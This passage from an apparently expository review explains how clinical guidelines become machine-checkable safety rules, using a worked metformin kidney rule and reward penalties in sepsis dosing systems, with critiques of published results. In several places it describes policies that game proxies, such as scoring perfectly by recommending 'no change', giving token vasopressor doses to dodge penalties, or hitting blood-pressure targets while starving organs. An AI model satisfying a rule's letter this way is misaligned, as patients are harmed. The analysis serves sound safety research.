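Clinical guidelines pose the same problem on a larger scale, and several groups now use language models to translate them into rules. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes software that searches a guideline for recommendations and identifies which patients each one covers, the condition that triggers it, the action and any exceptions. The software discards recommendations that name no concrete action or do not fit the pattern "if this condition, then this action". The discarded recommendations may matter just as much, so somebody should keep a list of them.

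In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn British guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer into 96 rules. One rule is that doctors should consider an urgent CT scan for anyone aged 60 or over who has lost weight and has at least one of seven other symptoms. Three clinicians checked every rule against the original text, using a plain-English version shown beside the code. They rarely found invented content. The most common fault was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". Without that word, the rule still recommends the scan, but the patient may wait much longer for it.

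Once a rule exists, ordinary code applies it more reliably than a language model does. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same guidelines. On one set of cases, fixed code reached the guideline's conclusion 96% of the time, against 84% for the best method that left the decision to the model. On another set the two were almost level, partly because the guideline often permitted several options. In both arrangements a language model still had to read the patient's record. When the task was to stage a lung cancer from the record, the system with fixed code was exactly right in 32% of cases at best, probably because the model had extracted the wrong facts and passed them to the code. The models tested were small, and larger ones may read records better.

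### Seven forms of rule

Most safety requirements for treatment fit one of seven forms. In the table, s is the patient's recorded state, a is the recommended action, d is the recommended dose and t is the time step. Most of the examples come from the current US label for the diabetes drug metformin, RemedyRepack's *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets, for oral use* (2026).

| Form | Formula | Example |
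|---|---|---|
| Dose ceiling | dₜ ≤ D | An adult takes at most 2,550 mg of metformin a day |
| Ban that depends on the patient's state | If sₜ is in the danger group B, then aₜ ≠ the banned action | No metformin if kidney function is below a set value |
| Cap on the rate of change | dₜ − dₜ₋₁ ≤ Δ | The daily dose of metformin rises by at most 500 mg a week |
| Cap on a running total | dₜ + dₜ₋₁ + … + dₜ₋₅ ≤ T | Six four-hour doses of fluid stay within a maximum for the day |
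| Duty to act | If the trigger occurs at time t, the action follows between t + Δ₁ and t + Δ₂ | A kidney test follows 48 to 72 hours after certain scans |
| Required direction | If x′ differs from x only in a worse danger sign, then f(x′) ≥ f(x) | The estimated risk of acid build-up does not fall when kidney function worsens |
| Duty to abstain | If a needed value is missing, or sₜ is outside the validated group V, then aₜ = "no recommendation" | No advice on metformin for a child under 10 |

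Even the simple forms can be translated incorrectly. The label also allows increases of 850 mg every two weeks, so a rule containing only the weekly increase would flag an acceptable prescription. A rule may also need to check the running total, because a limit on single doses can miss an excess that builds up over time. If a sepsis system recommends 530 mL of fluid at each of six steps in a day, each dose may look normal, but the patient receives more than three litres.

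A system can satisfy every limit and ban by recommending nothing, so only a duty to act catches errors of omission. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven standard ways to write safety conditions for a learning system, all of which limit something unwanted, such as a penalty or the time spent in an unsafe state. Some of these limits apply on average and others to every run, which makes a large difference in training. A developer can write a duty to act in this form by treating a missed action as a penalty, but the recorded state must then include the time since the event that triggered the duty.

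Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, expresses such duties directly. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, 2026) uses two temporal operators. "Always" means that a condition holds at every check, and "eventually" means that it holds at least once within a window. In the paper's example, a patient takes a blood-pressure pill at 7:00, and the pressure should fall within one to three hours. If it has not fallen after two hours, the software cannot yet report a breach. The paper's notation does not count events, so a separate counter checks that the patient takes two pills and has five blood-pressure readings a day.

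Their software also scores how badly a patient's care breaks a rule. If the target blood pressure is 110 to 140 mm Hg, a reading of 152 scores −12. These scores help staff deal with the worst breach first, but someone has to decide how being 12 mm Hg over the limit compares with taking one extra pill. The design has not yet been tried on real patients or devices.

A required direction applies to the model's estimates, not to any single recommendation. To test it, a developer worsens the kidney function in a patient's record and checks that the estimated risk from metformin does not drop. A model trained on hospital records could fail this test because doctors seldom give metformin to people with failing kidneys, so the records contain few cases of harm among them. The developer must also change any related values, or the altered record will describe a patient who could not exist. If a measurement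 is dangerous when too high or too low, as potassium is, the rule needs a different direction on each side of the normal range.

A system can meet the requirement to abstain only if it checks its data first. Wang, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding*, recommend automatic checks for implausible values, mismatched units and fields that contradict one another. They also say systems should defer to a clinician when the inputs are incomplete or conflicting, or when the case lies outside the scope the system was validated for.

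### A rule for metformin

Suppose a group of doctors sets the requirement "Do not give metformin to patients with badly failing kidneys." Metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, leaves the body through the kidneys, so it can build up when they fail. Lactic acid may then accumulate in the blood, a condition called lactic acidosis, which is very rare but often fatal without prompt treatment.

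The first decision is how to measure kidney function. American labels used to rely on creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. The Medical Letter explains that creatinine levels also vary with age, sex and muscle mass, so a frail old woman with poor kidneys may have the same result as a healthy young man. In 2016 the US drug regulator switched to the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which combines creatinine with details such as age and sex to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood (FDA, 2016). It is expressed in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface. There are different equations for eGFR, so the rule should name the one it uses.

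The current label rules out metformin below an eGFR of 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45. For patients already taking the drug, the doctor should reconsider it if eGFR falls below 45 and stop it below 30. The word "give" in the original request therefore covers at least three actions: starting, continuing and increasing the drug.

Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, coded only the first of these. Their diabetes system chooses among 13 actions, such as changing doses, leaving treatment unchanged or adding a drug from a particular class. If eGFR is below 30, the rule removes the option to add metformin. Doctors in the Singapore records followed this rule at 99.6% of the visits where it applied, and the learned policies followed it at 90.0% to 99.5%. But a policy that always recommended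 "no change" would score 100%, even if it left many patients with failing kidneys on metformin.

The rule also needs a limit on the age of the test. Under the label, patients should be tested at least once a year, and older people and others at risk more often. Nambiar and colleagues accepted any result from the past year. The rule below also accepts a result for 12 months, but for only three months if the patient is 65 or over or the result was below 60. The three-month limit is a judgement, in line with one of the published schedules for people with reduced kidney function.

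If there is no valid result, the software could assume that the kidneys are healthy, block the drug, or abstain and ask for a test. Assuming healthy kidneys defeats the purpose of the rule, and a permanent block would deny many people a useful drug. Abstaining is better because a blood test soon settles the matter. An old result below 30 should still block the drug, however, since severe kidney disease seldom goes away. The software then applies these steps in order:

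1. If the latest eGFR is below 30, whatever its date, block starting, continuing and increasing metformin, and recommend stopping it.
2. If there is no eGFR, or it is too old, make no recommendation about metformin and request a test.
3. If eGFR is from 30 to 45, block starting metformin, and ask the doctor to review it in patients who already take it.
4. Otherwise, allow metformin, subject to the other rules.

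A doctor may override a block by recording a reason, but the model may never do so, because the rule governs the software's advice and not the doctor's prescription. A hospital could let any doctor override step 3, where the label only has a recommendation against starting the drug, but require a kidney specialist's agreement to override step 1.

Here is the rule applied to five invented patients:

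| Patient | Latest eGFR | Result | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 54, not on metformin | 82, five months ago | Starting allowed | Yes |
| Ben, 71, on metformin | 26, three weeks ago | Stop | Yes |
| Chloe, 60, not on metformin | 38, last month | Starting blocked | Yes, under the US label |
| Dev, 49, not on metformin | None | No recommendation; test requested | Yes |
| Eva, 68, on metformin | 52, two months ago | Continuing allowed | No |

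Eva has been vomiting for four days and is badly dehydrated. A test today would show an eGFR of 19, but the rule uses only the earlier result. Such cases occur. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2016), a review of metformin, cites a study of 16 patients with lactic acidosis linked to the drug. Their eGFR averaged 20 on admission to hospital but 44 at an earlier test, so many would probably have passed a rule with a cut-off of 30.

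The developer could treat any eGFR from before an acute illness as out of date. This rule would help Eva if she saw a doctor who recorded the vomiting, but no rule in the software could protect her if she stayed at home and kept taking her tablets.

### Proxies and thresholds

The rule uses Eva's old eGFR as a proxy for her kidney function today, which is a proxy for the amount of drug in her blood, which is a proxy for her risk of lactic acidosis. The last link is weak, since the European Medicines Agency found no clear relationship between metformin levels and lactic acidosis. *Should Metformin Use In Patients With Chronic Kidney Disease Be Expanded?* summarises a review that put the incidence of lactic acidosis among metformin users at 3 to 10 cases per 100,000 patient-years, about the same as in people without diabetes. A system that follows the metformin rule perfectly might therefore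 prevent very little harm.

A system can also learn to satisfy a proxy in a way that harms the patient. In sepsis, mean arterial pressure is a proxy for blood flow to the organs. A large dose of vasopressor can raise the pressure to its target while depriving the gut or fingers of blood. Adding a second measure to the rule, such as urine output, makes it harder to satisfy the rule in a harmful way.

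Thresholds often look more certain than they are. European regulators ruled out metformin below an eGFR of 60 from 2001, relaxed this for the leading brand in 2014, and settled on 30 in a 2016 review. Norwegian guidelines used 40 at the time. The evidence could not establish the right threshold, because nobody had run a randomised trial of the drug's safety in patients with an eGFR between 30 and 60, and very few of the 5,476 reports of lactic acidosis in the European database included a kidney measurement.

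Developers can run the rule at several thresholds to see how much the choice matters. Raising the cut-off for stopping metformin from 30 to 40 changes nothing for Ana, Ben, Dev or Eva, but Chloe would have to stop the drug if she were already taking it. At 60, the rule would also take Eva off metformin. That would protect her during this illness but deny the drug to many people with stable, moderately reduced kidney function, even though, according to the European review, it lowers their risk of heart disease and death. Doctors who cannot agree on a number may still agree about particular patients who fall between two thresholds.

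A threshold also has to allow for the time between checks, because a patient can pass one at noon and another at four o'clock and still be in danger between them. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter rule at each check, with enough margin to keep the patient safe until the next one with high probability.

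### Exceptions and conflicts

KDIGO, an international group of kidney specialists, accepts metformin at an eGFR of 15 to 29 if the kidney disease is stable and the alternatives are unavailable or cause serious side effects. A computer can check the first condition once someone defines "stable". One metformin study, for example, required kidney function to vary by less than 30% over three months. The second condition is harder to check because few records have a field for whether the alternatives are unsuitable. Leaving this exception to the doctor's override is better than writing "unless clinically appropriate" into the rule, because that phrase would let almost anything through.

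Rules can also contradict one another. Suppose a developer caps changes in metformin at 500 mg a week in either direction. Ben takes 2,000 mg a day, and his eGFR has just fallen to 26. The kidney rule requires a dose of zero, but the cap allows nothing below 1,500 mg, so no dose satisfies both. The developer can easily fix this by capping only increases, because the label doesn't restrict decreases. Vasopressors are harder because sudden decreases in dose are dangerous too. If a patient's blood pressure is far too low and the dose is already at its ceiling, a rule that requires raising the dose conflicts with the ceiling, and a doctor has to decide.

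Nambiar and colleagues combine their rules by keeping only the actions that every rule allows:

A(s) = A₁(s) ∩ A₂(s) ∩ A₃(s) ∩ A₄(s)

The system then recommends the remaining action with the highest Q. Besides the metformin rule, other rules bar three more classes of diabetes drug for patients who have moderately reduced kidney function, have a history of pancreatitis, or are over 70. A 75-year-old with pancreatitis and an eGFR of 25 loses all four options but still has nine left, including insulin. With more rules, the set of allowed actions could become empty. Developers can check for this before training by calculating the allowed set for every patient state in their data. Where it is empty, they can rank the rules so that the more important one takes priority, or have the software abstain and call a doctor.

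### What training cannot encode

Training can use a requirement only if a computer can tell, from the patient's recorded state and the system's output, whether the system met it. The system must also be able to take the required action. The yearly kidney test requirement is easy to check, but none of the 13 actions in the Singapore system orders a test, so training cannot teach it to order one. Advice written in prose has no dose field to check, so developers usually score it against a checklist.

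Many of the things clinicians ask for depend on the screen, the staff or the hospital:

| Requirement | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Never recommend starting metformin below an eGFR of 30 | Training, with a check when the system is in use |
| Show the eGFR, its date and the rule that blocked the drug | Screen design |
| Let a doctor reject the advice and record why | Screen design and hospital policy |
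| Have someone answer an urgent alert within ten minutes | Staffing |
| Tell patients to pause metformin and call the clinic if they become dehydrated | Patient care |

Rules make it easy to show which requirement was broken. In the design by Franchini and colleagues, each alert identifies the exact part of the care plan that the patient's care has departed from. Likewise, if a rule removes a metformin recommendation because the patient's eGFR is 26, the doctor can see that reason. These explanations cover why the software refused something, but not why it prefers one permitted dose to another.

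Someone also has to be responsible for writing and updating the rules. Franchini and colleagues put clinicians in control of writing them, and their robot can apply a rule but cannot change it. The hospital must therefore update the rules when medical guidance changes. If a hospital had coded the creatinine rule before 2016 and never revised it, its software would still be blocking metformin for people who can safely take it.

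## Adding penalties for unsafe doses to the training reward

Once a computer can check a rule, the simplest way to use the rule in training is to subtract points whenever a decision breaks it. The AI Clinician's original reward had no such penalty because it depended only on whether the patient survived. Some sepsis systems still learn this way. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses a similar set of 25 dose combinations, with a reward of +1 for survival, −1 for death and no intermediate rewards.

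Safety engineers at York tried penalties in two projects. In one they penalised sudden changes in vasopressor dose. In the other they worked with the Imperial group that built the AI Clinician, and penalised extreme overdosing and underdosing.

### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) adapted a dosing system that the AI Clinician's developers had published separately. It uses a neural network to estimate Q for each of the 25 actions from 47 recorded measurements, instead of sorting patients into 750 groups. Survival to 90 days earned +15 and death −15. Smaller rewards at each step depended on organ function and on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The team trained the network on 20,938 patients from MIMIC-III and kept 2,160 others for the final test.

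A policy of this kind picks the dose it estimates to be best for the patient's current state, and its training does not penalize large changes from the last dose. Suppose that at noon the estimated Q is 8.1 for no vasopressor and 8.0 for the highest dose. By four o'clock the patient's blood pressure has fallen slightly, and the estimates are 8.0 for no vasopressor and 8.1 for the highest dose. Each estimate has changed by only 0.1, but the recommendation goes from no vasopressor to the maximum dose.

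The team measured such jumps using the median of each dose level: 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kg per minute. It counted a change of more than 0.75 between consecutive steps as dangerous, because doctors usually regard doses above 0.5 as high and rarely go above 1.0. The system recommended at least one such jump for 35% of the test patients, while doctors had made one for 2.6%.

The team then made two changes. It gave the network an extra input, the relative change from the previous vasopressor dose, and it added a penalty to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

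Loss = (error in Q)² + λ₁ × (amount by which Q is outside its allowed range) + λ₂ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The first two terms were already in the loss. The third is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows with the excess, and λ₂ sets its weight. A penalty in the reward lowers the Q-value of the unsafe dose and of earlier decisions that tend to lead to it, whereas a penalty in the loss targets only the recommendation at that step.

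| | Doctors | Original system | Retrained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a jump above 0.75 | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

Retraining removed more than three-quarters of the large jumps. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) conclude from almost the same figures that the system now meets the requirement that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice". They count 60 patients for the doctors. But 170 patients with large jumps is still about three times the doctors' number, and the requirement contained no figure, so the team could decide what counted as close after seeing the result.

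The definition of a jump is also narrow. Going by the medians, only a move between no drug and the top level exceeds 0.75. A move from the lowest dose to the top level is a change of 0.746, which would be about as hard on a patient, but it carries no penalty and does not appear in the table. A system could therefore satisfy the rule by recommending a trace of noradrenaline at one step and the maximum at the next. Limits on smaller jumps, or a penalty that rises steadily with the size of the change, would discourage such moves.

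It is also unclear which of the two changes caused the improvement, since the team made them together. One reason to suspect the new input is that the third term, as written in the formula, gives training almost no information about how to adjust the network. Training calculates how a tiny adjustment to each of the network's internal numbers would alter the loss, but such an adjustment almost never changes which of the five dose levels scores highest. The team's code may handle this differently. Part of the improvement may also come from the retrained system recommending vasopressors less often, which leaves fewer occasions for a jump.

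Some of the doctors' 57 jumps may have been gradual. This system's data, like the AI Clinician's, include only the highest vasopressor rate in each four-hour step. The data would therefore look the same whether a nurse raised the dose from zero to 0.8 gradually over four hours or all at once. Similarly, a recommended dose for the next four hours does not specify how quickly the nurse should reach it.

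### What the smoother policy gave up

The last row of the table shows that the system's lead over the doctors in estimated value fell from 3.74 points to 0.91 after retraining. About three-quarters of its apparent advantage disappeared along with the abrupt dose changes. Either abrupt dose changes save lives, which would surprise most intensive care doctors, or much of the original advantage was never real. Estimates based on doctors' past decisions cannot show which explanation is correct.

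Jia and colleagues also repeated the AI Clinician's mortality check. Patients again died least often when their doctors' doses matched the retrained policy's, which the team took as a sign that the policy was valid. But the same was true of the original policy, which makes dangerous jumps in dose in a third of patients, so passing this check is very little evidence that a policy is safe.

A further test identified which measurements influenced whether the retrained policy recommended any vasopressor. The organ-failure score had the most influence on both the policy's recommendations and the doctors' decisions. The policy's recommendations also depended on shock index, a recognised sign that a patient may need a vasopressor. This is partly reassuring, but the hazard comes from how much vasopressor the policy recommends and how quickly that amount changes, which the test did not cover.

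### Four scenarios that doctors called unsafe

The joint project began with another gap that Jia had noticed. The AI Clinician had no fixed rules to stop it from making obviously dangerous decisions, according to *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post by two members of the Imperial team. The post compares such decisions to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. Anyone can see that this is wrong without knowing the best route, although preventing it does not make the car safe in general.

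Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) followed the AMLAS method in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* and asked intensive care doctors to define extreme underdosing and overdosing of both drugs. The doctors refined the definitions over several rounds, limited by the data in the MIMIC-III records. Two of the resulting scenarios use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is. The team calls CVP a poor measure, but the closest one available in the data.

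| Scenario | Patient's condition (pressures in mm Hg) | Unsafe decision | Data points with this condition | Doctors made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP at most 55 and CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
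| D | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15, and more than 10 litres of fluid retained | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The team first tested the original AI Clinician, which made the unsafe choice less often than doctors in scenarios A, B and D. The difference in scenario C was not statistically significant. Doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the team repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs and found that the results did not depend on the exact numbers in the table.

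Next, the team subtracted 30 points from the reward each time a recorded decision matched one of the scenarios, and retrained the system by Q-learning. This method goes through the records step by step, moving the estimated value of the dose the doctor gave towards the sum of the reward that followed and the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A penalty therefore lowers the estimated value of an unsafe dose only where a doctor in the records gave that dose.

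The team found by trial and error that a penalty of 30 points was "necessary and sufficient to alter the AI policy". They chose the figure for its effect on the algorithm, so it does not mean that doctors judged an hour of untreated low blood pressure to be worth 30 points, or that all four scenarios are equally harmful.

### When doctors break the rule

Doctors at a leading teaching hospital left a MAP below 55 without meaningful treatment more than half the time. Scenario A classes these decisions as dangerous, but it seems more likely that many were reasonable than that the staff were neglecting most of their patients with very low blood pressure.

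Festor and colleagues trained a separate model for each scenario to predict when doctors would make the unsafe choice. In scenario A, doctors tended to make it when the patient had less organ failure, lower lactate and no sedation. They may have been tolerating low blood pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. In scenario B, the patients were sicker and the unsafe choices looked more like real lapses. The researchers suggest that some patients had needed a high dose earlier and stayed on it by mistake. In scenario D, doctors often gave large volumes of fluid to patients who were producing little urine, a common practice that may do harm without helping the kidneys.

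Some reasons for breaking a rule would not appear in the data. After certain brain haemorrhages, doctors deliberately keep blood pressure abnormally high so that blood gets through narrowed arteries, and they may do something similar after a head injury. Staff had also stopped trying to correct the blood pressure of some dying patients. The team tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had ended, but expects that some remained. These cases inflate the doctors' error rate, and the system learns the wrong lesson from them because the records don't show that the doctor had a different goal.

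A doctor may leave a patient with a blood pressure of 50 untreated because the family has decided to stop treatment, but the system doesn't have that information when it makes the same choice. The finding that the system broke the rules less often than doctors is therefore weaker evidence of its safety than it seems, because some of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions were right and avoiding them would have been wrong.

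### How much the penalty changed

Across all four scenarios, the team reports these totals for 984,269 data points:

| | Unsafe decisions | Compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | – |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 6% fewer |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 12% fewer |

The doctors' counts in the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Overlap between scenarios A and C could explain at most 356 of the extra 1,000, so one of the published figures is probably a mistake.

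About half of the 12% reduction was there before anyone added a penalty. The penalty cut unsafe recommendations from 20,079 to 18,929, a fall of less than 6%. That is a modest improvement for a training change designed around these decisions, and much smaller than the drop in dose jumps in the earlier study.

The way the AI Clinician groups patients may explain this. If the retrained version kept something like the original's 750 groups, it could recommend only one action for everyone in a group, whatever their exact blood pressure. If doctors left 100 snapshots in a group untreated, and MAP was below 55 in ten of them, only those ten would receive the penalty, so the average estimate for "no treatment" would fall by 3 points, not 30. The policy could easily keep recommending no treatment for the whole group, including the ten. A larger penalty would help those ten but make the recommendation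 worse for the other 90. A better remedy is to define the state so that it separates patients by the measurements the rule uses.

The retrained system also recommended low-dose vasopressors more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting untreated low blood pressure, which may well be true. But any dose above zero removes the penalty in scenario A, so a token dose avoids the penalty as well as an adequate one does.

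Festor and colleagues counted unsafe decisions in the training data, whereas Jia's team counted dose jumps in patients kept out of training. A policy may break a rule more often with patients who were not in its training data.

### Whether the statistical test fits

To compare the AI Clinician with doctors in each scenario, the team used a z-test:

z = (p_AI − p_doctors) / √(p(1 − p) × 2/N)

Here p_AI and p_doctors are the two rates of unsafe decisions, p is their average, and N is the number of data points in the scenario. This formula is meant for two separate groups, such as N patients treated by doctors and another N treated by software. In this study the data are paired, because both sets of decisions concern the same patients at the same moments. A test for paired data uses only the moments when either the doctor or the system was unsafe, but not both. If b is the number of times only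 the doctor was unsafe and c is the number of times only the system was, then z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

In scenario C, doctors were unsafe at 356 of 661 points. If the system had been unsafe at 330, an invented figure, the formula for separate groups would give a difference of 1.4 standard errors, too small to count as significant. The paired test would give 3.4, which is strong evidence, if the two disagreed at only 60 points, with only the doctors unsafe at 43 and only the system unsafe at 17. If they disagreed at 330 points, it would give 1.4 again. The team could therefore have missed a real difference.

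Both tests also treat every data point as independent, but each patient contributes many, and someone whose pressure stays low all night may supply a long run of nearly identical ones. This makes differences look more certain than they are, especially in scenario B, which has 118,869 points. The usual solution is to resample whole patients and see how much the difference varies. The p-values are therefore not a reliable measure of how certain the reported differences are, though the differences themselves may still be correct.

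### What an estimated value of 99.5 could mean

The team also estimated the value of each policy at 0 for doctors, 99.5 for the original system and 90 for the retrained one. They concluded that safety need not reduce performance.

These numbers are hard to interpret. If survival scores +100 and death −100, as in the original AI Clinician, a value of 99.5 would mean that only two or three patients in 1,000 die, and a value of 0 would mean that half of the doctors' patients die. In the original study's data from the same hospital, about 19% of patients died within 90 days, which corresponds to a value of about 62 before discounting. Discounting makes the 99.5 even harder to explain, because with the original discount factor of 0.99, a patient certain to survive scores at most 99 unless the record ends at the first step.

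So the figures cannot be survival rates in another form. The top figure's narrow spread (the middle half of its values over 2,000 resamplings runs from 99.5 to 99.5) does not make it more believable, because an estimate that depended on a few patients, nearly all of them survivors, would look just as stable.

The gap between 99.5 and 90 is also ambiguous, because the team scored the two systems with different rewards. Festor and colleagues point out that a policy judged with penalties will score lower than one judged without them. One penalised decision for every three patients would be enough to produce the whole gap, even if survival did not change. Scoring both policies on survival alone, and reporting rule-breaking separately, would show whether the penalty worsened the policy's performance. The existing figures do not support the claim that performance was unaffected, and in Jia's study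 the estimated drop in performance was large.

### The price of breaking a rule

A penalty sets a price, and the price can be worked out in lives. If p is the estimated probability of survival, and survival and death score +100 and −100, the expected score is

V = 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

Each percentage point of survival is worth 2 points, so a penalty of 30 is worth 15 percentage points. Take a patient with a MAP of 52, for whom leaving the pressure untreated breaks the rule in scenario A. The estimates below are invented:

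| Estimated survival if untreated | Estimated survival with treatment | Score if untreated, after the penalty | Score with treatment | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 30 | 50 | Treat |
| 80% | 66% | 30 | 32 | Treat |
| 80% | 60% | 30 | 20 | Leave untreated |

The policy still makes the forbidden decision whenever it estimates a gain of more than 15 points of survival. This is reasonable only if the estimates are good, and confounding could distort them because doctors tended to leave low pressure untreated in patients who were less ill and more likely to survive anyway. The result in the third row of the table can therefore occur even when treatment would have helped. The penalty has to outweigh this bias as well as any real benefit, and nobody knows how large the bias is.

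Because future rewards are discounted, the survival gain needed to offset the penalty for breaking a rule rises from 15 to nearly 18 percentage points when the survival reward is still 17 steps away. Four forbidden decisions in a row incur a total penalty of almost 120 points, equivalent to about 60 percentage points of survival. If a team moved from four-hour to one-hour steps without changing the penalty per step, the same period of bad treatment would incur about four times the total penalty.

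A developer could try to stop a policy from accepting forbidden doses in exchange for survival by making the penalty larger than 200, the difference between the scores for survival and death. But then a patient who survives after a single forbidden dose scores less than one who dies without any. Even with a penalty of 30 points, this happens after seven forbidden decisions: the survivor scores 100 − 210 = −110, and the patient who dies scores −100. Training on these scores could favour a policy that avoids forbidden doses even when the patient dies as a result.

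*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a system for emotional-support conversations that is trained with a penalty for unsafe replies to high-risk users. In theory, the probability of such a reply falls to zero as the penalty grows without bound. Real penalties are finite, so the paper presents this result as a motivation for its design, not a guarantee. After training, the safe option had the higher estimated value in 90.8% of high-risk cases.

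### Other ways to set a penalty

Penalties can differ in size. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts 3 points for contraindicated advice, 2 for invented facts or a missed warning sign, and 1.5 for a missed critical question. The reward multiplies these figures by further weights and, within each of two groups of failures, counts only the worst one, so that related mistakes are not penalized twice. As a result, an invented fact adds no further penalty if the same conversation contains contraindicated advice.

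A penalty can also rise with the amount of treatment, without any threshold. *medR* (2026), a method for designing rewards, does this because systems that aren't penalized for treatment tend to use intensive treatment to mask a patient's decline. Such a penalty discourages treatment for every patient, including those who badly need it, so a developer who uses one has to check that the system doesn't withhold needed treatment. The same work also tested rewards written by a language model. The resulting policies put survival above everything else and matched doctors' decisions less closely.

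Training can also adjust the weight of a penalty automatically until the system breaks a set of rules no more often than a chosen target. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) applied this to sepsis, with rules from international guidelines, such as no high-dose vasopressor before adequate fluid. Doctors in MIMIC-III broke the rules 7.9% of the time. A policy trained without the penalty broke them 18.2% of the time, and one trained with it 7.8%. The penalty lowered the policy's estimated value only slightly, from 0.591 to 0.582. These results are not directly comparable with those of Festor and colleagues, because the rules and methods differ, but they show that a penalty can remove more than half of a system's violations.

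### Penalties or prohibitions

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that hard clinical exclusions "should not be represented only as large negative rewards", because optimisation can trade them off against other rewards. The 15-point trade-off is an example. No doctor on the team agreed that 15 points of survival make a forbidden dose acceptable, and the number follows from a setting that someone chose because it changed the policy. Zhao regards all reward weights as judgements about what matters, and thinks a study should report how its policy changes when the weights do. He also wants developers to list in advance the rules that nobody should break.

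Adding a penalty changes how often the system makes obviously dangerous decisions, but all 25 actions remain available after retraining. The penalty therefore does not limit the actions open to the system, although Festor and colleagues describe their constraints that way. The system still has no fixed rule against obviously dangerous decisions, which is the hazard Jia identified.

Penalties also have advantages. They need only a small change to the reward and work with ordinary training methods, so a team can add a rule, retrain and check the result. They also allow a recommendation when rules conflict, whereas strict prohibitions could rule out every option. Because training takes future penalties into account, the system can learn to steer patients away from states in which breaking a rule would otherwise bring more reward, which a filter that only removes forbidden doses at the last step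 cannot do.

The most common argument for penalties is that they allow exceptions. This is an advantage in medicine, since a strict ban on high-dose vasopressors above a MAP of 95 would be wrong for some patients with brain haemorrhages. But a system trained with a penalty makes exceptions where the estimated gain is large, and these are not always the cases where a doctor would make them. If the record has no field for the haemorrhage, the system cannot tell that patient from one whose dose someone forgot to reduce, so it will make exceptions for both or for neither. A prohibition that a doctor can override for a stated reason leaves the decision to someone who knows about the haemorrhage.

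The choice therefore depends on the rule, and doctors' own behaviour gives a rough indication of which rules they treat as absolute. In the Singapore diabetes records, they almost never started metformin in patients with failing kidneys, so a developer could reasonably make that rule a prohibition. But they broke the rule in scenario A more than half the time, so the team would have to narrow it before making it a prohibition, perhaps to a very low pressure that persists for several hours in a patient with rising lactate and no limits on treatment.

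A system can also use both a penalty and a limit. Wang and colleagues penalise vasopressor use in the reward, to keep it low where possible, and set a separate safety limit of 8.5 millimoles per litre on blood lactate. Vasopressors are often necessary but always have some drawback, so it makes sense to weigh their use against other goals. The lactate limit is meant for a level of danger that improvements elsewhere should not offset.

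## Training to a stated limit

To use a penalty, a developer has to decide how many points to subtract for an unsafe dose, and doctors have no experience with such points. They can more easily say how much of a harm they would accept, such as dangerously low blood sugar in at most 3% of patients. Constrained training uses that limit directly, searching for the model or policy with the greatest benefit among those that keep the harm at or below it.

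### An alert that must catch 90% of cases

A sepsis alert is a simple case. The model gives each patient a risk score, and the software raises an alert when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. Suppose doctors require the alert to catch at least 90% of sepsis cases, which amounts to a limit of 10% on missed cases. The developer then looks for the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms and still catches 90%. Here are two thresholds for the same model, tried on 1,000 invented patients, 50 of whom have sepsis:

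| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| False alarms | 190 | 95 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 19% | 30% |

The higher threshold halves the number of false alarms but misses too many cases to meet the 90% floor, so the developer has to use the lower one. With a penalty, the developer would have had to decide how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. The lower threshold catches five more cases but raises 95 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing a case is worse than 19 false alarms. The 90% floor also implies such a judgment, although nobody had to state it. Doctors should therefore see the number of false alarms before they settle on a floor, because nurses who have to answer 235 alerts to find 45 cases may begin to ignore the alerts.

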